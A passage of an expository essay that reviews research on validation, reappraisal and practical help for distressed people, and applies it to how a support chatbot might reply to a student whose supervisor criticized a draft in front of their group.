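Nils and Rimé built on an experiment that Stephen Lepore and colleagues published in 2004. In it, 261 female students in the United States and Spain watched a film dramatizing a gang rape. Some then talked to a listener who validated their reactions, and some to a listener who challenged their reactions by suggesting a more hopeful view. Others talked alone or not at all. According to Nils and Rimé, only the women with the challenging listener recovered better than those who hadn't talked.

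This is hard to reconcile with the 2000 experiment, in which a validating listener did help. Disagreement alone is unlikely to have helped in 2004, because the invalidating listener in 2000 made talking less useful. The challenging listener disputed what the event meant and offered another meaning. Telling a student "You're overreacting" disputes their feelings without offering another way to interpret the event.

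Films are a poor substitute for stressful events in people's own lives. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) asked 115 people, most of them undergraduates, to write for 15 minutes about such an event. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and half wrote in a way that encouraged reappraisal, for example about opportunities that had come out of the event. Each person then got an empathic message, a reappraising message, or no reply. The messages appeared to come from another participant, but Batenburg and Das had written them in advance.

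Batenburg and Das found that among people who had freely expressed their feelings in writing, negative emotion averaged 1.64 out of 5 after a reappraising message, 2.35 after an empathic one and 2.19 after no reply. The difference between the empathic message and no reply was small enough to be chance. People who had already reappraised in writing felt about the same whichever reply they got. Batenburg and Das had expected a reply to work best when it matched the way the person had written, with empathy helping the first group most.

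However, the reappraising message also praised the writer ("I admire the way you dealt with this situation") and told them that they would cope better next time, so praise may explain some of the benefit. In the empathic message, the sender claimed to have been through something quite similar, which may have seemed insincere because the message mentioned nothing from the writer's story. Each group had only about 19 people, and nearly half of all participants wrote about events from two or more years earlier. Batenburg and Das measured emotions only after the message, so they could compare the groups but couldn't tell how much anyone's distress fell.

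In *When Chatting About Negative Experiences Helps—and When It Hurts* (Lee, Orvell and colleagues, 2020), participants discussed their own bad experiences in an online chat, which is closer to the student's situation. Some got prompts to recount the upsetting details, and others to see the experience from a broader perspective. The second group had less negative affect and a greater sense of closure afterwards, and more often used "you" to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want". Instead of supplying the new interpretation, a listener may therefore only need to ask the student, "What usually happens to people's first drafts in your group?"

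### Can acknowledging a feeling change the appraisal?

Some researchers who study comforting would say these experiments set up a false choice. Brant Burleson and Daena Goldsmith proposed in 1998 that good comforting works through "conversationally induced reappraisals". In their account, the listener's acknowledgment encourages the person to talk about their feelings, which helps them make sense of the event and reappraise it themselves.

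Researchers in this tradition rate messages by how *person-centered* they are, meaning how explicitly they acknowledge and explore the other person's feelings and treat them as legitimate. "It's only a draft, forget about it" would score low, while "It must have hurt to hear that in front of everyone. What was going through your mind?" would score high.

Burleson and Goldsmith agree with Rimé that distress falls when the appraisal changes. They disagree about whether telling a sympathetic listener is enough to change the appraisal or the listener has to introduce something new. Burleson and Goldsmith's approach is attractive in the student's case because the student was at the meeting and knows things the listener doesn't, such as whether the supervisor treats everyone's drafts this way.

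High and Dillard (2012) combined 23 studies and found that more person-centered messages had better results. The link was stronger for perceived effectiveness than for actual effectiveness, and it was weaker in studies where a trained confederate did the comforting. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, note that earlier research has linked validation with less negative emotion and invalidation with more.

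But the least person-centered messages dismiss the feeling altogether, so better results for person-centered messages are good evidence that acknowledging a feeling helps more than dismissing it, and much weaker evidence that it helps more than a considerate reframe. Nils and Rimé's results also count somewhat against Burleson and Goldsmith, since sympathy alone left viewers' beliefs about human nature unchanged. The test wasn't quite fair, though, because the sympathetic listeners worked through a fixed list of questions in ten minutes at most, while a skilled comforter would have followed up on the answers.

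### What people would like to hear

People who imagine being upset usually want comfort. In *Sense or sensibility* (2017), 276 adults in one experiment and 187 in another imagined an upsetting situation and rated four possible replies from a friend: comfort, a reframe, comfort followed by a reframe, and a reframe followed by comfort. They liked the reframe alone least, rating it below comfort alone by d = 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second.

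People who imagined being angry or sad strongly disliked getting only a reframe, while people who imagined worry or regret were more open to it. This may be because angry and sad people feel certain about what has happened, whereas worried or regretful people still have questions that a new perspective might help answer. A reframe may therefore annoy the student if they are angry with the supervisor, but they may welcome it if they are worried about the degree. Neither experiment included shame, the most likely emotion here. Listeners can also easily misjudge what a person wants.

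Whether comfort or reframing came first mattered little. In the first experiment, people slightly preferred comfort first (d = 0.23), mainly when they had imagined a generally bad day. This result did not replicate in the second experiment.

Some of the reframes were also harsh. One vignette in the second experiment described a friend's suicide, and the reframe was that at least this was what the friend had wanted. Many people would reject that reply even if they had no objection to reframes in general.

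People talking about their own experiences had similar preferences in *One size does not fit all* (2023), which reports two experiments with 50 and 268 participants. They found validation the most comforting reply. The only kind of reappraisal they considered equally helpful was temporal distancing, which means looking at the event from further away in time. A listener could ask the student, "How do you think you'll see this meeting in a year?"

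People may not be good judges of which reply helps them. Batenburg and Das found almost no correlation between how highly people rated a message and how they felt after reading it. Their participants also found the reappraising message as pleasant and supportive as the empathic one, so reappraisal needn't be unwelcome.

### How strong the case is for relief and for recovery

The evidence that a listener's reframe lowers distress is reasonably consistent, but the experiments are small, and small samples often exaggerate an effect. Most participants were young, many were students, and women outnumbered men. The outcomes were mainly people's own ratings, and people may feel awkward saying they are still very upset after a friend has insisted they look on the bright side.

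The evidence for recovery is thinner still. It comes mostly from people who watched a film twice, two days apart. They had no reason to think about the film in between, whereas the student will see the supervisor again next week. None of these experiments tested whether reframing a person's own trouble still helped a month later.

Sympathy seems to relieve loneliness but not distress, since it left Nils and Rimé's viewers less lonely but no less upset. Similarly, *Predicting the likelihood and amount of fading, fixed, flourishing, and flexible positive and negative affect of autobiographical memories* (2024) found that the more people had talked about a memory, the better its positive feelings had lasted or grown, while its negative feelings were unaffected. If a friend says only "That sounds horrible, I'm so sorry," the student may feel much less lonely that evening but find the thought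 of the next group meeting just as painful.

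## Inviting and reading a disclosure

If simply telling a machine about the meeting eased the student's distress, the wording of a chatbot's reply would hardly matter.

### Does telling a machine help?

In 2018, Ho, Hancock and Miner ran a study using people in place of chatbots, because chatbots were still too clumsy for a conversation about feelings. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, 98 people took part through an online chat platform. One of the researchers describes the design in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Some participants talked about a concern and how they felt about it, and others about their schedule for the day. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but every partner was a person.

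People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who talked about their schedule. The benefit was the same whether they believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. But a human wrote all the replies, so the experiment can't show that a machine's replies help. It also measured only how people felt straight afterwards.

People also seem willing to confide in a machine. *Digital Confessions* (2024) compared human and chatbot partners in an experiment with 286 people. Participants reported disclosing equally intimate things to both, though they feared judgment less with the chatbot and trusted the human more. Less fear of judgment could matter a lot to a student who has just been criticized in front of an audience. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small gain in openness from presenting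 a chatbot as a person, but that gain doesn't justify deceiving someone in distress. Whether people choose AI support may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing AI partners with human strangers.

Journaling is a useful comparison for talking to a chatbot because it lets people express themselves without getting a reply, but the results are mixed. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which venting to a chatbot lowered negative affect more than journaling did among young adults who were at least moderately worked up. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, regular friendly chats with an AI did no better than journaling on most emotional outcomes, and self-esteem fell after the chats but rose after journaling.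 Those chats were everyday conversations, though, and the self-esteem result came from an exploratory analysis.

### Ten conversations with Pepper

*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) followed people over a longer period. The 34 participants who completed the study were adults in Britain who cared for a sick, disabled or elderly friend or relative without pay. Each talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot, over Zoom twice a week for five weeks. In each session, Pepper asked three scripted questions about everyday topics such as work, money or social life, and a hidden experimenter triggered each line. Pepper offered no reframes, so any benefit had to come from talking and feeling heard.

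The caregivers opened up over time. In Laban and colleagues' statistical model, a typical answer grew from about 52 words in the first session to about 111 in the last. On a 7-point scale, mood averaged 4.90 before a conversation and 5.24 after it. Loneliness fell by about half a point over the ten sessions. Stress was 0.42 points below its starting level halfway through, but only 0.24 below at the end. How burdened they felt by caregiving didn't change.

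Laban and colleagues also asked caregivers about nine mental strategies for handling emotions. After the five weeks, the caregivers reported more acceptance, more positive reappraisal and less blaming of others, each by about 0.3 points on a 5-point scale. None of these changes would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running nine tests.

The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Loneliness and stress might have fallen over those weeks anyway, and a paid half-hour away from caregiving could have improved participants' mood by itself. The questions were also deliberately non-sensitive, which makes this a weak test of disclosing distress. Still, the pattern looks a lot like Rimé's relief without recovery, since people felt somewhat better after talking but were just as burdened by what troubled them.

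### Putting a feeling into words

One reason telling anyone, even a robot, helps may be *affect labeling*, or putting a feeling into words. Saying "I'm ashamed" may weaken the shame slightly, even if the person isn't trying to change it. In a typical experiment, people see an unpleasant picture, such as a frowning face, together with a word such as "sadness". Several studies have found that this reduces reported distress, bodily signs of it, or activity in brain regions that respond to threat, but others have found no such effect.

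In *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) tested what happens when people name an emotion and then try to reappraise. They showed 80 people 24 unpleasant pictures twice. The second time, one group just looked, one said aloud the main emotion they felt, one thought of a less upsetting story behind each picture, and one named the emotion before thinking of a story.

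Naming an emotion without reappraising did not change how people felt. Reappraising alone lowered unpleasant feelings by 1.66 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.63 when people had named the emotion first. The difference is very large (d = 1.21), though the true figure is probably smaller, since each group had only 20 people. People who did both tasks also had less time to reappraise, because every picture stayed up for about 12 seconds. Nook and colleagues ran a second experiment with 60 people to address such concerns, and naming again made reappraisal less effective. They suggest that a name may "crystallize" a vague bad feeling into a definite emotion that is harder to change.

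The finding is a reason not to ask "What exactly are you feeling?" immediately before a reframe, but it isn't a reason to avoid the subject of feelings. Nook and colleagues also cite an experiment in which healthy people who labeled their reactions to recorded stories felt less negative after regulating them. And the student has had hours to work out what they feel, while the people in the picture experiments had seconds. The finding may also be a reason not to name the feeling for the student. "It sounds like you feel ashamed" could be wrong, and if Nook and colleagues are right, it could also fix in place a feeling the student hadn't settled on. "That sounds painful" acknowledges the feeling without naming it.

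### What the student's message reveals

An invitation to disclose usually covers more than feelings. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of reframing with AI, had people write for 10 to 15 minutes about a current stressful situation. The instructions were to describe what had happened and what was still going on, how they felt about it, and what deeper thoughts it brought up. These prompts cover the event, the emotion and the appraisal, but not how much the person can do about the problem or what they want from the listener. A chatbot has to know both before it can choose a reply.

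The student typed two sentences without any such invitation. Here is what a careful reader could get from them.

| What to read | What the student wrote | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The supervisor criticized a draft in front of the group | What the supervisor said, whether it was fair, whether other people's drafts get the same treatment |
| Appraisal | "Obviously not cut out for this": a judgment of ability, stated as certain | Whether "this" means the draft, the degree or research in general; whether the student also blames the supervisor |
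| Intensity | Strong words ("tore apart", "obviously") but no named emotion | How upset the student is now, and whether it is getting better or worse |
| Controllability | Nothing direct | Whether there is time to revise, and whether the student can safely raise the matter with the supervisor |
| What the student wants | No question and no request | Comfort, another view, help with the supervisor, or just someone to listen |
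| Signs of danger | None stated | Whether the despair goes beyond research; whether the supervisor's behavior amounts to bullying |

The right-hand column is longer. Going straight to "One bad meeting doesn't define you" means guessing at four or five of its entries, including that the meeting was a one-off, that the student wants another view, and that the supervisor's comments don't need dealing with.

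Controllability is easy to misjudge because it differs for each part of the problem. The student can't undo the meeting, can probably revise the draft, and might be able to change how the supervisor gives feedback. The last row differs from the others because a sign of danger changes the purpose of the conversation. Nothing in this message suggests danger, but two sentences are too little to rule it out.

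### How well people infer what someone wants

*I hear you (not)* (2018) reports three experiments on whether listeners can tell if someone wants comfort or a different perspective. In the first, 187 people described to a camera a relationship they had worried about losing, as if on a video call with a friend. Some were told to tell the story in a way that would get the friend to offer comfort, and others to offer a different perspective. Those seeking comfort used more emotion words, such as "I feel sad". Those seeking a different perspective talked more about how they judged the situation and more often asked outright what the friend thought.

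By that standard, the student's message is slight evidence that they want another view, since it contains two appraisals and no emotion words. But the differences were modest, and people given no particular instructions fell in between, so one message is not enough to conclude much.

Listeners still missed these signals. In the second experiment, 200 people read a friend's account of being cheated on or laid off, in versions that emphasized emotions, appraisals or neither. Readers of every version thought the friend wanted comfort much more than another perspective. The third experiment used milder stories with 224 people, and in one version the friend asked three times for the listener's own experience, feelings and thoughts. Even these requests did not make readers more likely to think the friend wanted a different perspective. How upset the friend seemed mattered more, and readers who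 perceived more distress thought the friend wanted more comfort.

The assumption that people want comfort will be right more often than not. The storytellers in the first experiment mostly wanted it, even those told to seek another view. But the assumption fails someone who wants help thinking, and if listeners ignore even a direct request, that person has no easy way to correct them.

### How well language models read appraisals

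Researchers have mostly tested language models on a different task, identifying a writer's appraisal and emotions from a text. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test, and its co-author Gross also developed the process model. The researchers collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, each about 95 words long. The writers explained how they had interpreted the event, rated it on 22 appraisal scales, and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read the text and guessed the writer's answers, as did six language models.

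The best models did about as well as the human readers or slightly better. On the appraisal ratings, where a lower error score is better, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.357, GPT-5.2 scored 0.365 and the human readers averaged 0.389. Both models were also better than people at identifying the writer's negative emotions. The human readers were a fairly weak comparison, because they were strangers who could not ask the writer anything. These error scores also favor cautious guesses near the middle of the scale, so a model could beat individual readers without understanding the writer any better.

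Models performed worst on accountability (who is responsible), control (whether anyone can change the situation) and certainty (how sure the person is of what happened or will happen). They did better at judging whether an event mattered to the writer. A model will therefore easily detect that the meeting was important to the student and went badly, but it is less likely to infer correctly whether the student blames the supervisor or thinks the draft can be saved. The choice between a reframe and practical help should depend on those two facts.

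A second weakness is that models treat people as more typical than they are. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 Americans and eight models were given everyday situations from a set of 270, each with a named emotion, and rated how they would see each situation if they were in it. The models' ratings varied less within each emotion than people's did, and separated different emotions more sharply. The models also agreed with each other more than groups of people did. Giving the models demographic profiles to imitate didn't fix this. A model that classifies the student as ashamed may therefore assume typical shame, in which people blame themselves, and overlook the possibility that the student also thinks the supervisor was unfair.

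### Reading intensity in real conversations

Benchmarks use finished accounts, but a chatbot gets whatever the person types. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a support chatbot in daily use. Nineteen adults had 1,093 sessions with it over two weeks and rated their feelings before and after each one. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from their words, and participants did not see its estimates.

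Quan and colleagues' chatbot estimated how pleasant or unpleasant people felt fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68 and an average error of 1.2 points on a 9-point scale. It estimated how agitated or calm they were poorly, with a correlation of 0.24. Eight participants described conversations in which it identified the kind of feeling but misjudged its strength. One said it took their emotions "way too extreme", and another pointed out that venting isn't the same as being angry. The model received only a transcript of what people said, so it had no information about their tone of voice. It also had a profile of each user and notes on earlier sessions, which wouldn't be available in a chatbot's first conversation with the student.

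The student who wrote "tore apart" could be in tears, or might talk like that about every meeting. This ambiguity is a limitation because laboratory evidence suggests that very intense emotion may call for something other than a reframe at first.

Participants rated the chatbot's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but these ratings were only weakly related to how accurate its estimates were. So the chatbot may have misread a student even if they reply "Exactly, you get it."

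### Can a model reason its way to a better reading?

Some results suggest that a developer can reduce these errors by having the model work through the person's appraisal before it answers. In Quan and colleagues' comparison, reasoning in steps based on appraisal theory reduced the average error for pleasantness from 1.33 to 1.20. Belay, Ameer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that prompts based on theories of emotion beat ordinary step-by-step prompts across five models. A prompt that asked about bodily arousal and how the person interprets it worked best for stress and for the intensity of emotions, while one based on appraisals tended to work best for the severity of depression.

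Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, trained a model to set out the facts, the person's needs, their appraisals, their emotion and a strategy before replying. This list is close to the table above. The trained model did better than most alternatives, but in role-play with simulated users rather than with people in distress.

By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that every model predicted the appraisal ratings better when given the writer's own explanation of how they saw the event. Most models did worse when given an explanation they had generated themselves. Claude's score for identifying negative emotions fell from 0.639 to about 0.58, and GPT's from 0.630 to about 0.53. The models tended to write these explanations in exaggerated emotional language, which may have skewed their predictions.

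These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Belay and colleagues scored models against annotators' labels, while Sun and colleagues used the writers' own reports. Reasoning may help a model interpret a text as most outsiders would, but it can't supply facts that the person left out.

### Asking or guessing

Sun and colleagues' comparison of writers' own accounts with models' guesses is the best available evidence for asking. The writers' explanations helped most on accountability, control and certainty, where the models were weakest, but did little to help models name the emotion. The writers had also answered guided questions on five aspects of the event, far more than a chatbot can reasonably ask someone who is upset.

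In Quan and colleagues' interviews, 14 of the 19 participants valued clarifying questions, and one felt understood after "going back and forth three, four times". But another found the questions off the mark, and a third said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you". On average, participants felt slightly worse by the end of sessions in which they corrected the chatbot, and better by the end of other sessions. Making the correction probably didn't make them feel worse, since the system asked for one only when people felt poorly understood.

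None of these studies randomly assigned people to either a chatbot that asks what they want or one that guesses, so the case for asking rests partly on inference. Asking also reveals only what people would like, and they are often poor judges of which reply will help. Still, a wrong guess is likely to do more harm than a short question. Human listeners guess that the speaker wants comfort almost regardless of what they hear, and nothing suggests that a model can reliably infer a wish the student never expressed.

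The question should be easy to answer and come after some acknowledgment, so that it doesn't feel like a form to fill in. For example, a chatbot could write, "Getting that kind of criticism in front of everyone sounds painful. Do you want to think it through, or just tell me about it for now?" If the student chooses to think it through, the chatbot should next ask what the supervisor said, because that helps show whether the criticism was fair, what the student can fix, and how certain "obviously" is. If the student ignores the question and writes three more angry sentences about the meeting, they probably just want to talk about it for now.

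## Choosing between comfort, reframing and practical help

Once a listener has some idea of what happened and how the student feels, the next stage is selection. *Identifying the determinants of emotion regulation choice* (Matthews, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides this stage into deciding whether to change the emotion at all and, if so, how. In a conversation, the listener has five options.

| Move | What it might sound like | What it acts on |
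|---|---|---|
| Listen | "Tell me more, if you like." | Nothing directly |
| Validate | "Most people would feel awful after a meeting like that." | How the student sees their own feeling |
| Reframe | "Could a good researcher get comments like that on an early draft?" | The appraisal |
| Help solve the problem | "Which comment would you need to deal with first?" | The situation |
| Shift attention | "What could you do tonight that has nothing to do with the draft?" | Attention |

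Listening and validating are what people usually mean by comfort. The listener has to decide which move comes first and which to leave out.

### How strong the emotion is

People are less inclined to reappraise when an emotion is strong. Stanoi (2024) describes an influential finding by Gal Sheppes and colleagues that people who could choose how to handle upcoming material preferred reappraisal when it was mild and distraction when it was intense. Matthews and colleagues reviewed 219 studies and combined 51 tests of the link between intensity and choice of strategy, finding an average correlation of 0.61. That is roughly equivalent to 80% of people choosing distraction for intense material and 20% choosing it for mild material. Results varied widely, though, and a few tests found almost no relationship.

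Effort probably explains part of this. Ortner, Ste Marie and Corno (2016), in *Cognitive Costs of Reappraisal Depend on Both Emotional Stimulus Intensity*, had people do a simple reaction-time task while reappraising pictures, and found that reappraisal took more mental effort when the unpleasant pictures were more intense. Matthews and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more willing to reappraise very unpleasant images if it took less effort. A listener who offers a reframe does some of that work, so a student who is too upset to think of another interpretation might still be able to use one.

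People seem to follow a similar rule when they help others. In *Do People Choose the Same Strategies to Regulate Other People's Emotions*, Matthews, Webb and Sheppes (2022) found that intensity again influenced whether people chose distraction or reappraisal to regulate someone else's emotion.

A popular strategy isn't necessarily an effective one. Mitchell and colleagues sent people through a haunted house without telling them how to manage their fear, and found that distraction was less successful than reappraisal when emotions were intense. How strongly people felt didn't predict which strategy they used. Other participants, who only forecast what they would do, expected to use distraction more often than those who went through the house did. *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not explain variance* reanalyzed 12 datasets covering 1,511 people, mostly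 psychology undergraduates. Choosing distraction when distress was high and reappraisal when it was low was not significantly linked to better mood or fewer depressive symptoms.

There is still some reason to be careful with reframes when someone is very upset. Ford and Troy (2019), in a review of the costs of reappraisal, cite evidence that it works less well in intense situations. They also describe a study in which firefighters who more often tried to reappraise intense material in the laboratory were at greater risk of post-traumatic stress symptoms if they had faced traumatic events. If the student is in tears, it makes sense to acknowledge the feeling briefly and leave the reframe for later in the conversation, but the case for actively distracting them is weaker.

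### Whether the student can change the situation

Revising the draft might help the student more than feeling better about it. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) tested this kind of trade-off with 170 people in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health* describes the procedure. People who had recently been through a stressful event reported their stress and depression online. About a week later, they watched sad film clips and tried to see them in a more positive light, which measured their skill at reappraisal.

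Greater skill at reappraisal was associated with fewer depressive symptoms among people whose stress was uncontrollable, such as those with a sick spouse, but with more symptoms among people whose stress was controllable. Troy's example of a controllable problem, which is uncomfortably close to the student's situation, is trouble at work because of poor performance. Seeing that trouble less negatively could make someone less inclined to change the situation.

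Troy and colleagues measured how well people could reappraise a film, but someone with that skill may not use it on their own problems. Haines, Gleeson and colleagues made this point in *The Wisdom to Know the Difference* (2016) and instead measured how much people used reappraisal in daily life. About ten times a day for a week, they asked 74 people how much control they had over events and how much they had tried to see things differently. People who reappraised more when they had less control reported less depression, anxiety and stress.

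This result didn't replicate when Willroth, Young and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 285 US adults in *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"*. They found no evidence that people who matched their use of reappraisal to how much control they had showed greater well-being. Troy and Mauss were on the team, so the replication wasn't run by hostile critics. The replication doesn't refute their 2013 finding about skill, but it removes an important reason to think the pattern matters in daily life.

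The risk also depends on what a reframe changes. "It's only a draft, everyone will have forgotten by Friday" lowers the stakes, and could leave the student with less reason to revise. "The second half needs work, and you know how to do that" replaces a judgment of the student with a task. Smith and colleagues (2021) found a comparable difference during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reappraisal could help people feel better while reducing their protective health behavior, but this reduction didn't appear when people used it to increase positive emotions connected with others. A person's ability to change their situation therefore seems a better reason to add practical help than to avoid reframes.

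### A test of matching with written replies

Most of this research concerns people who regulate their own emotions. *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness* (Shu, Bolger and Ochsner, 2021) examines a situation much closer to a chatbot's task. Its 131 participants wanted support with either anxiety about money or sadness about losing a close relationship. Each wrote about the problem and got a written reply from a stranger. The researchers had trained some of the strangers to suggest ways of changing the situation and others to suggest another way of seeing it.

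Shu and colleagues expected practical replies to suit anxiety, because an anxious person sees a threat they may still be able to avoid. They expected reappraisal to suit sadness, because a sad person sees a loss they can't undo. The table shows the replies' average helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for differences in participants' traits.

| Emotion and type of reply | On reading it | A month later |
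|---|---|---|
| Anxious, change the situation | 5.07 | 4.63 |
| Anxious, reappraise | 4.39 | 4.17 |
| Sad, change the situation | 4.65 | 4.13 |
| Sad, reappraise | 5.33 | 4.87 |

The predicted pattern appeared and lasted a month, but the evidence for it is weak. The matching effect on first reading was statistically significant only after adjusting for traits (p = 0.013 with the adjustment, 0.09 without), and none of the pairwise comparisons between types of reply was significant. These results are also ratings of helpfulness, which can differ from how much a reply lowers distress.

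Helpers may also overestimate the benefit of matching. In another part of the research, helpers rated advice as much more useful than emotional support for anxious people (7.91 against 6.78 out of 9). The anxious people themselves expected the two to be about equally useful (7.05 and 6.93).

Shu and colleagues didn't test shame. But the student may also be anxious about next week's meeting or sad about having lost the supervisor's good opinion. Planning for the meeting would help with the anxiety, while finding another view of what the criticism meant might help more with the sadness.

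### Whether the student is ready for another view

In *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations*, Rimé, Paez and colleagues argue that soon after an emotional event, people refuse to give up the goals it has blocked. They "stand by their initial appraisal" and don't yet feel ready to see the event another way. The student's "obviously" fits that description. If Rimé and colleagues are right, reframing the meeting an hour afterward could easily start an argument about whether it was that bad.

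They offer this to explain why talking so rarely brings recovery, but they don't support it with an experiment that varied the timing of a reframe. In Nils and Rimé's study, viewers benefited from a friend's reframe minutes after a disturbing film, but they had no career at stake and so may have had less reason to defend their first interpretation.

Signs that a person is ready to reappraise are probably a better guide than how long ago the event happened. A student who asks "Am I overreacting?" is already questioning the appraisal, even if the meeting has only just ended. A student who answers a gently offered alternative view with "You don't get it, everyone was staring at me" isn't ready, and the listener should go back to acknowledging how bad it felt.

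### Whether the reading is true

Sometimes a person is distressed because they have understood a bad situation correctly. In that case, reframing means encouraging them to believe something false, or to care less about something that should matter to them.

Ford and Troy describe several possible downsides of reappraisal. In economic games, people who reappraised to reduce emotions such as moral outrage accepted more unfair offers. In a risk-taking game, people who reappraised to reduce their fear took bigger risks. People who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

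Discrimination is a harder case. Ford and Troy cite a 2011 study by Perez and Soto of Latinx people in the United States and Puerto Rico. Among those who faced high levels of racial oppression, people who reappraised more had more depressive symptoms, while among those who faced little, they had fewer. This conflicts with the rule about controllability, under which reappraisal should help with racial oppression because one person can do very little about it.

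Ford and Troy acknowledge the conflict and suggest that reappraisal may backfire when a threat concerns someone's identity, because feeling better can seem to deny what they have been through. Perez and Soto instead propose that oppression leaves little room for another interpretation. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, and the link is only a correlation. But there is also an ethical reason not to offer a false reframe, which would hold even if false reframes worked.

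A listener can often reframe one part of a message and leave another alone. *Compassionate reappraisal and rumination impact forgiveness, emotion, sleep, and prosocial accountability*, for example, describes how people who have been wronged can acknowledge the harm in full and still see the wrongdoer as a human being who needs to change. In the student's message, "My supervisor humiliated me" may be accurate even if "I'm not cut out for this" is wrong. A chatbot can leave the first claim open and question whether the second follows.

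### What the person wants and is used to

If the student says "Please don't try to fix this, I just need to tell someone", the chatbot should listen, unless there is a sign of danger. Shu and colleagues recruited people who wanted support because earlier researchers had proposed that open support helps only those who want it. The student also has to do the reappraising, and is unlikely to try if they asked for something else.

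People don't always choose what works best for them. Shu and colleagues cite a study of couples looking at unpleasant pictures, in which people felt less distress when their partner chose the strategy than when they chose it themselves. In another study they cite, however, people regulated their emotions better alone than when a therapist told them which strategy to use. A partner may know what usually works for someone, but a therapist they have just met or a chatbot in its first conversation lacks that information.

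Wenzel, Philippi and Kaurin's 2025 analysis of 13 studies also suggests that personal fit matters. According to the University of Wuppertal's summary, well-being was higher among people who used strategies they could carry out successfully, and there was little sign of a general skill at managing emotions. It may therefore be useful for a model to ask, "What has helped after a bad meeting before?"

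Culture probably also affects the choice of strategy, but researchers have hardly tested this. In their meta-analysis, Matthews and colleagues counted one test of cultural context and 51 of intensity. Some students will find it unthinkable to challenge a supervisor. A chatbot can't safely infer this from a name or a country, so it should ask whether people in the student's department confront their supervisors before suggesting it.

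### Three policies

A listener could follow one of three general policies across all these conditions: comfort first, reframe early, or choose the response that fits the situation.

The best argument for comforting first is that a listener knows little at the start. Validation requires no facts about the supervisor, doesn't contradict the student, and encourages them to say more. Participants in Quan and colleagues' trial felt understood when acknowledgment came before advice. But listeners easily stop at comfort. In *Regulating Others' Emotions in Daily Life*, 119 students reported how they had tried to change other people's feelings. They made the other person feel valued more often than they used reappraisal, distraction or humor, but in preliminary results they rated it as less effective.

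*Reframe early* has the best experimental support for lowering distress, since the viewers who heard a reframe from a friend were still less upset two days later. People also don't always reappraise unprompted. Matthews and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less likely to reappraise an image if simply looking at it was the default. And a listener who waits for a better moment may not get one, because half of the sessions in Quan and colleagues' trial lasted less than three minutes. The main objection is that reappraisal often fails. Ford and Troy report that in laboratory studies, between a third and a half of participants felt worse after trying to reappraise than when they responded naturally. Those participants had to think of their own reappraisals, so a listener's suggestion might work better. But a listener who speaks too early may suggest something untrue.

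The case for matching replies to situations is that no single reply can suit both a student with a weak draft and a student whose supervisor is abusing them. Quan and colleagues built a matching rule into their chatbot. For mild distress, the chatbot tended to suggest changing the situation if the person could control it and seeing it differently if they couldn't. For strong distress, it tended to suggest shifting attention if the situation was controllable and calming the body if it wasn't. Timing and personal context could override these defaults.

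Mood improved whichever of the four strategies the chatbot chose, with no detectable difference in the amount of improvement. Each strategy may have worked because the chatbot used it in the right situation, or the choice may have hardly mattered. The trial can't show which, because the chatbot never picked a strategy at random.

None of these studies compared the three policies directly, but the evidence counts against precise matching. The large studies of daily life found no benefit from fitting reappraisal to intensity or controllability, and Shu and colleagues found only a small effect of fitting the reply to the emotion. These results are much weaker evidence about extreme cases. They aren't evidence that a listener can safely reframe abuse, or that it makes no difference whether the reframe is true.

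A sensible default would therefore be to offer a sentence of comfort, ask about the facts, and then offer a reframe or practical help in the same conversation. People who imagine getting both comfort and a reframe seem to care little about the order, so a listener loses almost nothing by starting with comfort. The listener should depart from this default when the person's reading of their situation is accurate, when they explicitly ask for a particular response, or when their distress is overwhelming. Smaller differences in how intense the distress is, or how much control the person has over the situation, should affect only the emphasis.

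### The choice in three versions of the message

In the first variant, the student writes, "My supervisor tears my work apart in front of the whole group every week. I'm obviously not cut out for this." In the second, they write, "They've just dismissed me from the program. I'm obviously not cut out for this."

| Condition | Original message | Every week | Just dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Unclear | Unclear, possibly building up | Probably very high |
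| Controllability | Can probably revise the draft | Hard to change alone | Low, unless there is an appeal |
| Truth | One meeting doesn't show a lack of ability | The treatment may well be unfair | The dismissal is real and may say something about the work |
| Readiness | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably low |
| First move | Validate and ask | Validate and ask | Listen and validate |
| Next move | Reframe, then help with the draft | Practical help with the supervisor | Check for an appeal deadline, reframe later |

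The default works well for the original message. After acknowledging the hurt and asking what the supervisor said, the chatbot can fit the reframe to the student's answer. If the supervisor found the structure confusing, the chatbot can suggest that a badly organized draft is a different problem from being unable to do research, and offer to help plan the revision. If the student says they only wanted to vent, the chatbot should keep listening instead.

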